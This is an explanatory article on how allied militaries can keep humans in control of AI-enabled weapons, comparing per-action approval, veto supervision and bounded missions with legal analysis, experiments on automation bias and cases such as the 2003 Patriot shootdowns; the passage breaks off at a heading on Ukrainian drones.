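# Human control over military AI among allies: approving each action or setting a bounded mission

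## What does it mean for a person to control a weapon that uses AI?

Governments broadly agree that people must stay in control of weapons that use artificial intelligence (AI), but they mean different things by control. A person may approve each use of force before it happens, or may set the targets, area, time and number of strikes and let the weapon act at its own speed within those limits. For a country fighting alone, the choice depends on its own law and policy. The problem is harder for allies, because one state's drone may act on another's sensor data in an operation that a third commands, and each state must still obey its own rules. Diplomats have discussed such weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade without agreeing on binding rules. A conference in November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and the talks will continue until 2028, according to *You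 cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon system, once activated by a person, identifies, selects and applies force to targets without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, explains how this works in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed or a radar signal, and the weapon strikes when the readings match a "target profile", a general description of a type of object. The person who activates the weapon therefore knows what type of object it should hit, but not which one, or exactly when or where, and most of the difficulty about human control comes from this uncertainty.

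A weapon does not need AI to pick targets within limits set by a person. The ship-defence guns Phalanx and Goalkeeper date from the 1970s and use no AI, as the human-factors researcher Schraagen points out in *Bounded Autonomy*. Operators set minimum and maximum values for properties such as speed and angle of approach, and the gun fires at anything that fits, including friendly objects. A loitering munition applies the same principle over a wider area. It flies a search pattern until its sensors find a match, then dives into the target. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, notes that some loitering munitions already use computer vision, a form of AI, to recognise targets, usually with a person approving the strike, though reports from Ukraine describe munitions that use force without approval in the last stage of flight.

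AI that only recommends targets differs from an autonomous weapon. A decision-support system sorts intelligence, looks for patterns or proposes a course of action, and a person then chooses what to do. The ICRC excludes such systems from its definition of autonomous weapons, along with weapons that only steer themselves or lock on to a target that a person has already picked. The distinction is less clear when people are busy, and decision-support systems can then raise much the same worry as autonomous weapons. Bode warns that the person at the end of the process may be "ornamental rather than meaningful", because people under stress tend to defer to what the system shows them.

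### One strike from start to finish

The targeting chain is the sequence of detecting an object, identifying it, deciding to strike, striking and assessing the result. Suppose a coalition wants to fly transport aircraft over a dry plain tonight. An enemy unit there has two lorry-mounted radars that guide anti-aircraft missiles. The coalition has an armed drone whose software can recognise that model of radar lorry.

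People made decisions about this strike long before tonight. Engineers chose the data used to train the software and decided how the operator's screen would show a doubtful match. According to Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, human control starts here, with the code, because unrepresentative training data can make a weapon systematically misidentify targets. Mission planning comes next. Intelligence staff work out where the radars are usually parked and who lives nearby. A commander decides whether to use the drone and, if so, over what area, against which kinds of object and for how long. Schraagen adds that targeting can occupy hundreds of people for months, which makes the popular picture of one person pulling a trigger rather misleading.

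Tonight the steps come faster. The drone's camera picks up a lorry, and a person or a machine must decide whether this particular lorry is the right target, a step called target selection. Release is the moment the missile leaves the drone. Recall is the last chance for a person to abort the mission or switch off the drone, if the radio link works and there is enough time. Afterwards, staff assess what the missile hit and whether the second radar still needs attention.

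Schraagen points out that "target selection" can mean either picking out an object once the weapon is active or specifying beforehand what will count as a target. People always do the specifying, so Schraagen concludes that even loitering munitions are in fact under human control. That reasoning seems too broad, because people also decide how much pressure will set off a landmine, yet nobody controls whom the mine kills. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues instead that human input in the earlier phases cannot substitute for control while the weapon is in use. The two sides disagree mainly about whether early decisions can ever be enough, and how specific they would have to be.

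### What the law asks, and of whom

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, places three duties on anyone who attacks.

The duty of distinction requires armed forces to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. A military radar is fairly easy to classify because it is military by nature. A civilian lorry that an army has requisitioned is harder to classify because it is a lawful target while it carries soldiers to the front, but for most purposes not before or after.

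Proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Both the harm and the advantage can change with circumstances. A radar that is a lawful target alone on the plain might be an unlawful one beside a clinic, and destroying it is worth less if the transport flight has been called off.

The duty to take precautions covers how the attack itself is conducted. *Autonomous control is human control* (2018), an article on the ICRC's blog, summarises the duty as requiring attackers to do everything feasible to make sure the target is legal, choose the means that minimise expected civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if circumstances change.

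These duties bind people and the states or armed groups they fight for, not machines. The treaty addresses some of the precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC reasons from this that a machine may carry out technical tasks, but a person must determine whether the attack is lawful and remains accountable for that decision. This is demanding with an autonomous weapon because the user does not pick the individual object to strike. On the ICRC's reading, the user must therefore assess, at the moment of activation, every strike the weapon could make across the whole area and period, allowing for foreseeable changes. A commander can attempt that for radar lorries on an empty plain, but it is close to hopeless for requisitioned lorries, since families may be fleeing in vehicles of the same shape.

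The ICRC acknowledges that not all lawyers accept its premise that the attack begins at activation. The three duties also do not require the same arrangement for every weapon. According to the 2018 article, relying on an autonomous weapon may satisfy them in some circumstances, while other cases may need a good deal of direct human involvement.

### Three places to put the human decision

In the earlier example, the drone has found a radar lorry on the plain at ten past two in the morning. A bus with passengers aboard has broken down fifty metres from the lorry, a situation nobody planned for.

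With *per-action approval*, or a "human in the loop", a person must authorise each engagement. The software marks the lorry and sends a picture to an operator, and the drone fires only if the operator approves. The operator sees the bus and refuses. If the enemy jams the radio link, the drone cannot fire, so the radar will still be working when the transports arrive.

Under *veto supervision*, also called having a "human on the loop", the machine acts unless a person watching it stops it in time. The operator's screen shows the lorry and a countdown of, say, twenty seconds. An operator who recognises the shape beside the lorry as a bus can cancel the strike and save the passengers, but if the operator is looking at another drone, the missile launches when the countdown ends.

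In a *bounded mission*, the commander gave authority for the whole mission at midnight. The drone could fire up to two missiles at a specified model of lorry, within a set rectangle of ground, until four o'clock. These restrictions are the mission limits, along with any stop conditions, which set out when the weapon must cease. At ten past two the drone needs no further approval, and it fires unless a limit set two hours earlier prevents it. The passengers on the bus are safe if the rectangle left out the road. They are also safe if a stop condition forbids firing with another vehicle within two hundred metres, provided the sensors can detect the bus in the dark.

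The same hardware could be used with per-action approval, veto supervision or mission limits. The first two are forms of *direct control*, which a person exercises while the weapon is selecting and engaging targets. Mission limits are a form of *indirect control*, which a person exercises beforehand. Both terms are used in the Group of Governmental Experts, which discusses autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty. In May 2025 the group's chair asked delegations whether the law always requires direct control, and several allied governments said it does not (Varella 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*).

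Human Rights Watch (2025) complained at that meeting that nobody had properly defined direct or indirect control. It took the chair's paper to imply that a kill switch is direct control and preset parameters are indirect. It argued that a kill switch is useful only to the extent that the operator has time to use it, and that limits become less useful the further ahead somebody sets them, because civilian harm and military advantage both depend on conditions at the time of the attack. On the plain, the operator has twenty seconds to use the kill switch and the limits are set a little over two hours ahead, and neither is obviously the better safeguard. A rectangular mission area that excludes the road protects the bus more reliably than a tired operator does, but only against a danger that the commander foresaw.

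### "Meaningful human control"

In March 2013 a British minister assured Parliament that the operation of weapons would "always be under human control". Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns against the harm weapons cause, responded the next month with *Killer Robots* (2013). The paper cited a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note, which described it as "only a small technical step" from an aircraft that reports a target to a supervisor to one that fires based on its own sensor data. According to the note, such an attack would be entirely legal if the controlling system had appropriately assessed the principles of international humanitarian law. Article 36 considered a promise of human control too ambiguous to rely on if it was compatible with that passage.

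The group asked instead for "meaningful human control over individual attacks", with three minimum requirements. The people planning and launching an attack need adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's likely effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. The group considered setting a mission's parameters "clearly not sufficient" by itself. A token approval was not sufficient either, and a later briefing from Article 36 (2015) explained that control must amount to more than pressing a button when a computer indicates it. The British government did not adopt the group's position on parameters. In a Commons debate that June, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013), a minister offered the reassurance that a person always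 sets the parameters when defensive systems run in automatic mode.

The language still spread quickly. Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that people should keep "meaningful control over weapons of war", as reported in IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*. At a CCW meeting of experts in May 2014, many states welcomed the concept as a basis for discussion. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) examined its appeal in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014). People could understand the concept without technical knowledge, and it gave governments an aim they might share without having to predict how the technology would develop.

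The vagueness of "meaningful human control" also helped it gain support. UNIDIR noticed that speakers were dropping the words "over individual attacks", so the control might be over a single attack, certain functions or the weapon in general. Some took the phrase to require a person to decide on every target, while others thought a reliable, predictable design could satisfy it. Article 36 did not insist on its own wording, and in a briefing quoted by the Australian Army Research Centre it accepted "appropriate" or "necessary" human judgement or involvement as the same idea or a similar one. UNIDIR doubted that a precise definition was needed, since IHL already works with undefined terms such as "unnecessary suffering". But if governments accept the phrase while each means something different by it, their acceptance is a poor guide to what they will do. A United Nations transcript records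 Australia's delegate telling the expert group that the phrase was vague, open to differing interpretations and not much help in clarifying how the law applies.

### Judgement and control

The expert group's current draft, the *Rolling Text* (2025), instead uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines two ideas that are better kept separate. Judgement is deciding whether and how to use force, such as whether to send the drone tonight, against what, and at what risk to people on the ground. Control is the set of measures that keep the weapon's effects as intended, including testing, mission limits, the radio link and the off switch.

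Australia and the United Kingdom made roughly this distinction during the May 2025 discussion, according to Varella. South Africa instead defined control as direct operation of the weapon, with human oversight throughout the targeting process, and judgement as the higher-level decision to authorise its use. Germany thought that control already includes some judgement. The disagreement has practical consequences, because laboratory testing counts as human control under Australia's definition but would hardly count under South Africa's.

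A person can exercise judgement over a weapon without having much control over it, and the reverse is also possible. A commander who thinks hard about the plain, the road and the flight schedule, then launches a drone that nobody has tested at night, has exercised judgement but has very little control. An operator who can veto the drone's actions, but whose view is too narrow to show the bus, has control but too little information to judge when to use it.

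## How does approval of each action work, and when does it give real control?

Under per-action approval, when the drone over the plain recognises a radar lorry, its software sends an operator a proposal, which might be a picture with the object outlined, a position and a score for how good the match is. The operator checks it against whatever else is available, such as a second sensor, a map of roads and protected buildings, or the reported positions of friendly troops. If the operator approves, the order goes back over the radio link and the drone fires. If the operator refuses or does not answer, the drone holds fire.

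Approving each action differs from veto supervision mainly in what happens when nobody responds, and a single switch can change a system from one to the other. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist with decades of experience of the system, describes two modes of Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

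An approval also goes out of date. The operator approves a strike on the lorry based on a picture, and if that picture is forty seconds old, a bus may have pulled up since. A sensible procedure would put a time limit on each approval and require a new one if the missile has not launched by then.

### What the person needs

A person's approval gives little control by itself. In *The End of the Loop* (2026), US Army lawyer DiNapoli argues for dropping the phrase "human in the loop", objecting that it sets no threshold for the quality of the human's involvement. The phrase covers both an operator who studies each target for ten minutes and one who clicks through a queue. For approval to give real control, the operator needs enough time, independent information, competence and the freedom to refuse.

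The time a person needs to approve an action depends on what they have to check. Confirming that a lorry carries a radar may take a few seconds in daylight, but finding out whether anybody lives in the building behind it takes longer and may mean asking somebody else.

The operator's need for independent information is easy to overlook. An operator who sees only the cropped picture that the software selected can check no more than whether it fits the software's label, such as "radar lorry". The operator cannot see a bus just outside the frame, or know that a patrol saw the lorry delivering water that morning.

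A competent operator knows what the target looks like and how the software tends to fail. Hawley concluded from Patriot that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, a fully automated system.

A commander's freedom to refuse an AI's recommendation depends partly on how refusing could affect their career. A contributor to the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy, points out that a commander who wrongly overrules the AI may look negligent, while one who wrongly follows it can say they used the most advanced tool available. A force that wants commanders to refuse when their own judgment calls for it would have to investigate bad approvals at least as thoroughly as bad refusals.

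### Forty proposals in ten minutes

Suppose the coalition has several drones over the plain and they produce 40 proposals in ten minutes. If a proper check of each proposal takes 45 seconds, that makes 30 minutes of work, so the coalition needs at least three reviewers to keep up.

Three reviewers are just enough. If the proposals arrive evenly, one every 15 seconds, each reviewer finishes one just as the next comes in, and nobody can pause. Any case that takes longer than 45 seconds puts them behind. If five of the forty take two minutes each, the total work rises to a little over 36 minutes and the coalition needs a fourth reviewer. If its rules require two people to check every strike separately, the original 30 minutes of work becomes an hour, and it needs six reviewers.

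A single reviewer who spends 45 seconds on each proposal gets through 13 in the ten minutes and leaves 27 waiting. The last proposal is about 20 minutes old when it gets an answer, too old to be useful for anything that moves. The reviewer could instead keep up by spending 15 seconds on each, a third of the time a proper check takes. Or the software could show only the 13 proposals with the best scores, so that no person looks at the other 27.

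The first of these choices is safer for the people on the ground, since no strike happens without approval, but it endangers the transport crews, who may meet a working radar. The same backlog would be far more dangerous under veto supervision, because the drones would strike every proposed target that the reviewer had not reached. Reviewers in a real headquarters would probably be pushed towards 15 seconds per proposal, because a commander can see a backlog on the screen but cannot easily see that the checks have become shallow.

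### Do people simply accept what the machine proposes?

Psychologists call over-reliance on a machine's advice automation bias. The opposite error, rejecting good advice because a machine gave it, is algorithm aversion. Both errors undermine an approval procedure, because an operator may approve a strike that kills the wrong people or reject one that would have disabled an enemy radar.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated drone mission with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. Participants saw eight pictures in quick succession, each marked as enemy or civilian. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and they had to identify it from memory. A robot, which had told them beforehand that it could make mistakes, gave a random opinion. Participants could then change their answer before deciding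 whether to fire. When the robot disagreed with them, they reversed their identification 58% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second. In those cases, accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the first experiment and from 65% to 41% in the second.

These participants could check the robot only against a fading memory. They were not soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real targeting procedure. The experiment shows how people behave when they lack independent information, and is weaker evidence about operators who can look for themselves.

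*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from details such as the shape of its wings and tail. After answering, they received advice from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The probability of switching after AI advice was about 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. A little familiarity with AI seems to make people more willing to defer to it than none at all. Switching was not always a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right.

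A newer experiment used the same game to measure error among future officers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. On the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to give the right answer, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. When the researchers kept only the trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the estimates were 8.3% and 18.2%. As a commander would want, cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had been through extensive testing as when it was still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two.

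The cadets were no better at accepting correct AI advice, which both groups rejected in about 45% of trials, although some of those people may simply have been confident in their first answer. Kahn and colleagues illustrate the danger of this error with the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

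Kahn and colleagues cannot say whether training caused the difference between cadets and civilians. The civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after three years in which AI became much more familiar, and the cadets were volunteers from one course. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review of earlier research, which found that people over-relied more on consistently accurate aids than on aids of varying quality. If so, an accurate targeting system may gradually make its reviewers inattentive, and a ten-round experiment would not detect that.

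The study closest to the real job is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Shandler, Shereshevsky and Gross. They built a replica of a real military targeting aid and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). They found no automation bias. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI, especially if the strike would cause heavy civilian harm. Giving participants more underlying detail removed the gap. Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limits. One may be that people judging a hypothetical strike for researchers have every reason to be careful and no other cases waiting.

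More detail does not always help people tell good advice from bad. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), an experiment outside the military, people who disagreed with the AI were only somewhat more likely to switch to its answer when it was right (48% of the time) than when it was wrong (34%).

Some of what looks like deference to machines may be deference to advice in general. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then gave them a dilemma that traded soldiers' lives against civilians'. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 49% of the cadets with a robot adviser changed their answer, as did 48% of those with a human adviser. Nearly all of them changed it again when the adviser then recommended the opposite. The groups were small, and because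 a dilemma like this has no correct answer, the result measures influence, not error. Still, it suggests that replacing the AI with a staff officer would not by itself make a commander's approval more independent.

Across these experiments, people seemed to defer to the machine often when they were unsure and could not check its proposals, and much less when they could check and had some training. These results do not support the common assumption that people will approve whatever a machine proposes. But none of the experiments had a reviewer work through a live queue for eight hours with real lives at stake, and worries about approval are mostly about that situation.

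### The Patriot shootdowns

Real operations are less reassuring. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. The batteries were running largely on automatic, so these were strictly failures of veto supervision rather than per-action approval. They are still relevant because the crews at the consoles had the power to prevent both launches but lacked most of what they needed to use it.

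The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed what had gone wrong. The electronic system that tells friendly aircraft from hostile ones performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises before the war. Links between air-defence units were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone". The Army had trained operators to trust software designed for a heavy missile attack, but the campaign involved nine engagements of enemy missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights. Patriot did well against the missiles, with eight successes and one probable success.

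In the F-18 incident, a step meant to prevent mistaken launches triggered one. After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before each launch, so they kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Radar interference then created a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that crews should prepare. But in automatic mode, a ready launcher with a target fires. The interceptor flew towards the false track, and its seeker picked up the F-18 instead. The officer had unknowingly approved an engagement. An approval step works only if the person taking it knows that it authorizes an engagement, and no other action on the console should have the same effect.

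Afterwards the Army and the Air Force both moved towards direct control. An Army briefing covered in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) recommended that crews run the system manually. The Air Force went further and stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this took Patriot out of action, because a ballistic missile often arrives before permission does; by luck, no more missiles came.

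Hawley is also sceptical about what a rule of human control achieves. Such systems had operated for about twenty years under a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody clearly defined. Developers and users would say it was met when there was little more than a "warm body" at the console. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer in the F-18 case, but Hawley thought it undeserved because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

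### The reports from Gaza

In 2024 the press reported that the Israeli military was using a system called Lavender to search for suspected combatants in Gaza. The case resembles that of the single reviewer, but on a very large scale. A passage from *Black Box Warfare*, quoted by a reader on Schneier on Security, summarises the reports: Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the campaign, people approved or rejected each one before a strike, and many operators took as little as 20 seconds.

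The Israeli military rejected this account. It said at the time that it did not use AI to identify militants, that such systems were tools for analysts, and that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. According to an article in the law journal Justice, the military's general principle is that only a commander can make the final decision to use force. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports that reviews lasted seconds were probably wrong. Based on later reporting, they think the important factor was how much uncertainty commanders were prepared to accept under Israel's rules of engagement.

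A principle about who decides doesn't establish how long they took, and the published accounts don't settle this either. Whether 20 seconds is enough also depends on the procedure. It could be adequate for a last confirmation of a file that several analysts had spent days building, but hardly as the only human check on a name produced by software.

If the reports are right, the haste also seems to have been largely a choice. Reviewing 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. Ten minutes each would take about 6,200 hours, roughly a month's work for 26 people at eight hours a day. A state at war can find 26 people, though finding 26 competent reviewers is harder. Missile defence is short of time because the missile is already in the air, whereas the time available to approve each name on a list depends largely on how many reviewers the army employs.

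### The case for asking a person each time

The best argument for per-action approval is that a person can notice when conditions change. An operator with a wide enough view can recognise the broken-down bus and wait. An approver can also ask whether the transports are still coming, which affects whether the strike is still proportionate.

Ramos (2026) makes this case in *We Shot the Wrong People*, drawing on experience leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan. Ramos contrasts the sky, which is fairly uncluttered, with a city street, where a child crouching by the road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Soldiers read intentions from context, and Ramos does not believe that software matching patterns in pixels can do the same, however much data it has. Ramos thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but not in close combat on the ground.

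Ramos's own story is about a human approval that went wrong. In 2009, twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the same place. Ramos authorised the platoon to engage, but it was the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos had human sources, elite soldiers and the authority to refuse, and concedes that an AI that flagged contradictions between the reports might have helped. The story is poor evidence that people judge better, but it gives more support to the other half of the argument, about responsibility, because Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility for it were Ramos's own.

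Responsibility is clear in that story because Ramos made the decision. It can become unclear again when an AI proposes the action. The Australian Army Research Centre describes a worry that soldiers will take less care if they can blame a technical aid. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, notes that Australian doctrine has not yet settled what standard a soldier must meet when acting on an AI recommendation. Approval lets investigators identify who authorized an action, but whether it is fair to hold that person responsible depends on whether they had the time and information to refuse. If they did not, naming them mainly protects whoever designed the procedure.

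### Speed and jamming

Some engagements are too fast for a person to approve each action, and defenders of approval should concede those cases. Hawley says that intercepting a ballistic missile is too complex and too quick for a person to take a direct part in each engagement. If a ship has 15 seconds to respond and a proper check takes 45, adding reviewers won't help, because they can divide up a queue of decisions but can't shorten any single one. In such cases a commander has to set limits in advance or accept veto supervision.

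Most targets leave more time than that. AI also saves much time before the approval step. Kahn and colleagues report that a US Army corps using the Maven Smart System, an AI targeting aid, needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. If software has cut hours from the search for a target, a 45-second human review is a small delay by comparison. The delay becomes more serious when the approver has to consult another country's officers first.

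Slowness can also be a benefit. International humanitarian law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armies have always left many lawful targets alone, partly because they could not get to them. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human process that finds a hundred legitimate targets in a year and an AI system that finds fifty a day. At that rate, an army could cause far more destruction without breaking any rule. Reviewers who insist on a proper check would keep the number of attacks down. Shereshevsky says this argument is theoretical, and it will not appeal to a commander whose own troops are under fire.

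Jamming is a harder problem for approval, because an enemy can protect the radar without shooting at anything, by cutting the drone's radio link. A force can reduce the problem by using links that are harder to jam or by putting the operator closer. It can also use far less bandwidth by sending the operator a still picture instead of live video and getting back only a yes or no. None of these measures guarantees a connection against a capable enemy.

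Jamming removes information as well as permission. A drone that cannot reach its operator also cannot learn that the flight is off, that friendly troops have moved, or that another sensor has seen the bus. The isolated Patriot batteries in 2003 could still fire, and their isolation was part of what made them dangerous. This is a better reason to require approval than the usual one, which is that a weapon that holds fire when cut off has failed in the safer direction. Holding fire is safer for the people on the ground, but the transport crews might not call it safe. A lost link is therefore a reason to want a weapon that can act alone, but also to be more careful about letting it do so.

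### Does approval come too late?

Another objection is that the decision is largely made before the operator sees it. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Synthesized Command & Control*, call the standard answer, human approval for lethal force, "as obvious as it is wrong". They argue that by the time an AI requests approval for a strike, it is already "far too late", because algorithms may have positioned the forces and ranked the targets, leaving the person to choose among the remaining options. Requiring approval at every earlier step would give up the speed that made AI attractive.

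On the plain, the software might have sent the drones to the eastern side because the radars were easier to recognise there. The operator could then make a sound decision about a lorry near a road without ever learning of the second radar to the west, where there was no road. A contributor to War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes this from automation bias, in which a commander sees several options and gives too much weight to the one the machine recommends. Here the software has removed the other options before the commander looks, so training people to be sceptical of recommendations would not bring them back.

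In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, Annett and Giordano propose building human preferences into the software from the beginning. Their scheme treats a system's behaviour as a spectrum, from slow-changing elements, such as the commander's intent and policy limits, to rapid reactions to local events. A weighting function determines how strongly the system expresses each kind of behaviour, depending on the mission and the acceptable risk. They offer no test of the idea, and they leave implementers the difficult task of turning "avoid unnecessary harm" into weights.

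Michael Santoro, who teaches management at Santa Clara University, reaches a similar conclusion for the Modern War Institute with a different argument. Every targeting system trades missed threats against mistaken strikes. Santoro thinks commanders and lawyers should set the balance beforehand, because a stressed operator with no more information than the system will not make that trade-off consistently. Santoro answers the objection that war is too unpredictable for rules by arguing that if a situation is too novel for a model trained on extensive data, there is little reason to expect one tired person to do better. Santoro thinks operators should instead watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong.

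*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a force has fielded a system. For example, if the screen cannot show a wider view, the operator will not get one during an operation.

The argument shows that late approval is insufficient, but late approval may still be useful. Neither the designers nor the commander at midnight could have known about the bus. Santoro's case also relies heavily on the operator having only the system's own information, which a force can change by giving the operator a second sensor or a telephone line to the patrol that saw the lorry. In a novel situation, an operator can also put off the decision, while a model must classify its input. Santoro would instead have people watch an automated system for signs of failure, but Hawley found, after 35 years of observing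 people do this, that they do it very badly.

A force can also address the missing options directly. The operator's screen could show what the software considered and discarded, and a second team could regularly examine a sample of the discards. Planners could ask for the target ranking with and without a given assumption. All of this takes reviewers' time. If each of the forty proposals came with one discarded candidate that took 15 seconds to look at, the work would grow from 30 minutes to 40, and the coalition would need a fourth reviewer.

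## How does a bounded mission work, and when does it give real control?

In a bounded mission, people do most of their work before the drone takes off. The commander's midnight order limits the drone over the plain by target, area, time and number of missiles. The order might also end the mission if headquarters cancels the transport flight. The drone decides whatever the order leaves open: which lorry to attack, exactly when, from which direction, and whether a doubtful shape counts as a match.

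The commander's ability to change or stop the mission depends mainly on the radio link. While it works, headquarters can cancel the mission, shrink the rectangle or veto a single strike until the missile leaves the drone. If the link fails, the only limits left are those the drone carries with it, such as the time limit, the edge of the rectangle and the number of missiles. The line about the cancelled flight is then useless, because the drone cannot receive the news. The commander therefore has to decide beforehand whether a drone that loses contact should carry on, hold fire until contact returns, or fly home.

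States accepted a version of this idea in 1907, when they agreed that certain naval contact mines had to become harmless once their user lost control of them. The ICRC wants a similar rule for autonomous weapons. If the user cannot monitor and deactivate the weapon in time, it should have a mechanism that destroys or neutralises it, with a backup that switches it off. Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* welcomes such mechanisms but warns against treating them as sufficient on their own. A drone that reliably shuts down at a set time can still hit civilians before then.

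### Target profiles

A commander thinks of the target as "radar lorries", but the drone can only take measurements, so the target profile defines the target using those measurements. For a ship-defence gun, the profile is a set of ranges for speed, angle and other measurements, which an officer can read. For the drone over the plain, it is probably a neural network trained on pictures of the lorry, which gives each object a score, plus a threshold above which the drone treats the object as a target. Nobody can tell what fits that profile by reading it, so people find out mainly by testing it on many objects, including ones it should ignore.

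Raising the threshold spares more civilian lorries but makes the drone miss more real radars, especially those under camouflage nets. A second sensor can help. If the profile also requires a radar signal from the lorry, a water tanker of the same shape is much less likely to match. The enemy crew can defeat this check by switching the radar off, but the radar then cannot guide missiles at the transports.

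An object that matches the target profile isn't necessarily a lawful target. The ICRC would therefore allow only target types whose legal status is likely to stay the same between activation and strike. Its example is an enemy submarine, because a merchant ship is unlikely to have the same sound, shape and course. Article 36 also favors narrow target types for a practical reason, since fewer unintended objects will then match the profile.

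The commander also has to know how the profile performs in the mission's conditions, including darkness, weather and enemy decoys. In the ICRC's view, activating a weapon without knowing what else could trigger it is an indiscriminate attack. Software that keeps learning after activation is a particular problem because it may change the profile the commander accepted.

### Ship guns, loitering munitions and the veto window

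Most autonomous weapons in use today combine mission limits with veto supervision. According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use them against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and almost always with an operator who can intervene. Ship-defence guns in automatic mode fit this description, as do active protection systems, which detect and fire at rockets or missiles approaching a vehicle.

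The veto window is the time between the operator learning what the machine is about to do and the last moment the operator can stop it. The ICRC describes the power to cancel without saying how long this window should be, and no single length would make sense because it depends on the threat's speed and distance. Suppose a ship first tracks a missile six kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second, and the gun has to open fire when the missile is two kilometres away. The officer has about 13 seconds to object. If the missile is three times as fast, the officer has a little over four seconds. A rocket fired at a vehicle from 100 metres away, at 200 metres a second, arrives in half a second, which is too little time for any crew member to assess it and veto the response.

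With the shortest windows, the crew exercises control mainly by deciding when to switch the system on. This can still be real control because few innocent objects fly straight at a warship at missile speed, the captain can check where friendly helicopters are before selecting automatic mode, and the crew can switch the system off when the threat has passed. However, the Patriot shootdowns show that friendly aircraft sometimes fit the target profile.

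Oktenli (2026), writing for the Modern War Institute, is less comfortable with this, arguing that if a system finishes an action before anyone can intervene, in practice it acted without authority: "The commander owns the consequence but never owned the decision." The criticism is persuasive when the veto is the main safeguard, but less so for the ship's gun, because the captain made a decision a few minutes earlier with a fairly good idea of what the gun might shoot.

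Oktenli would make the system pause before a high-stakes action and abort if authorisation does not arrive in time. A mechanism outside the AI would enforce the pause, so an enemy who deceives the AI would not also gain permission to fire. This amounts to per-action approval with a deadline, which would be fatal for a ship whose officer was slow to answer. But Oktenli would vary the approval requirement with the stakes. A drone could move or collect more sensor data on its own, while a loitering munition about to strike near protected civilian infrastructure would need a person's explicit approval.

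Mission limits are harder to apply to loitering munitions than to ship guns because the munitions move, may search for a long time, and can operate over populated land. If one dives from 1,000 metres at 50 metres a second, an operator has 20 seconds to call it off, provided the link holds during the descent and the munition accepts an abort command that late. The ICRC lists offensive loitering munitions among the developments that could erode today's fairly cautious practice.

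### Drones in Ukraine that finish the attack alone

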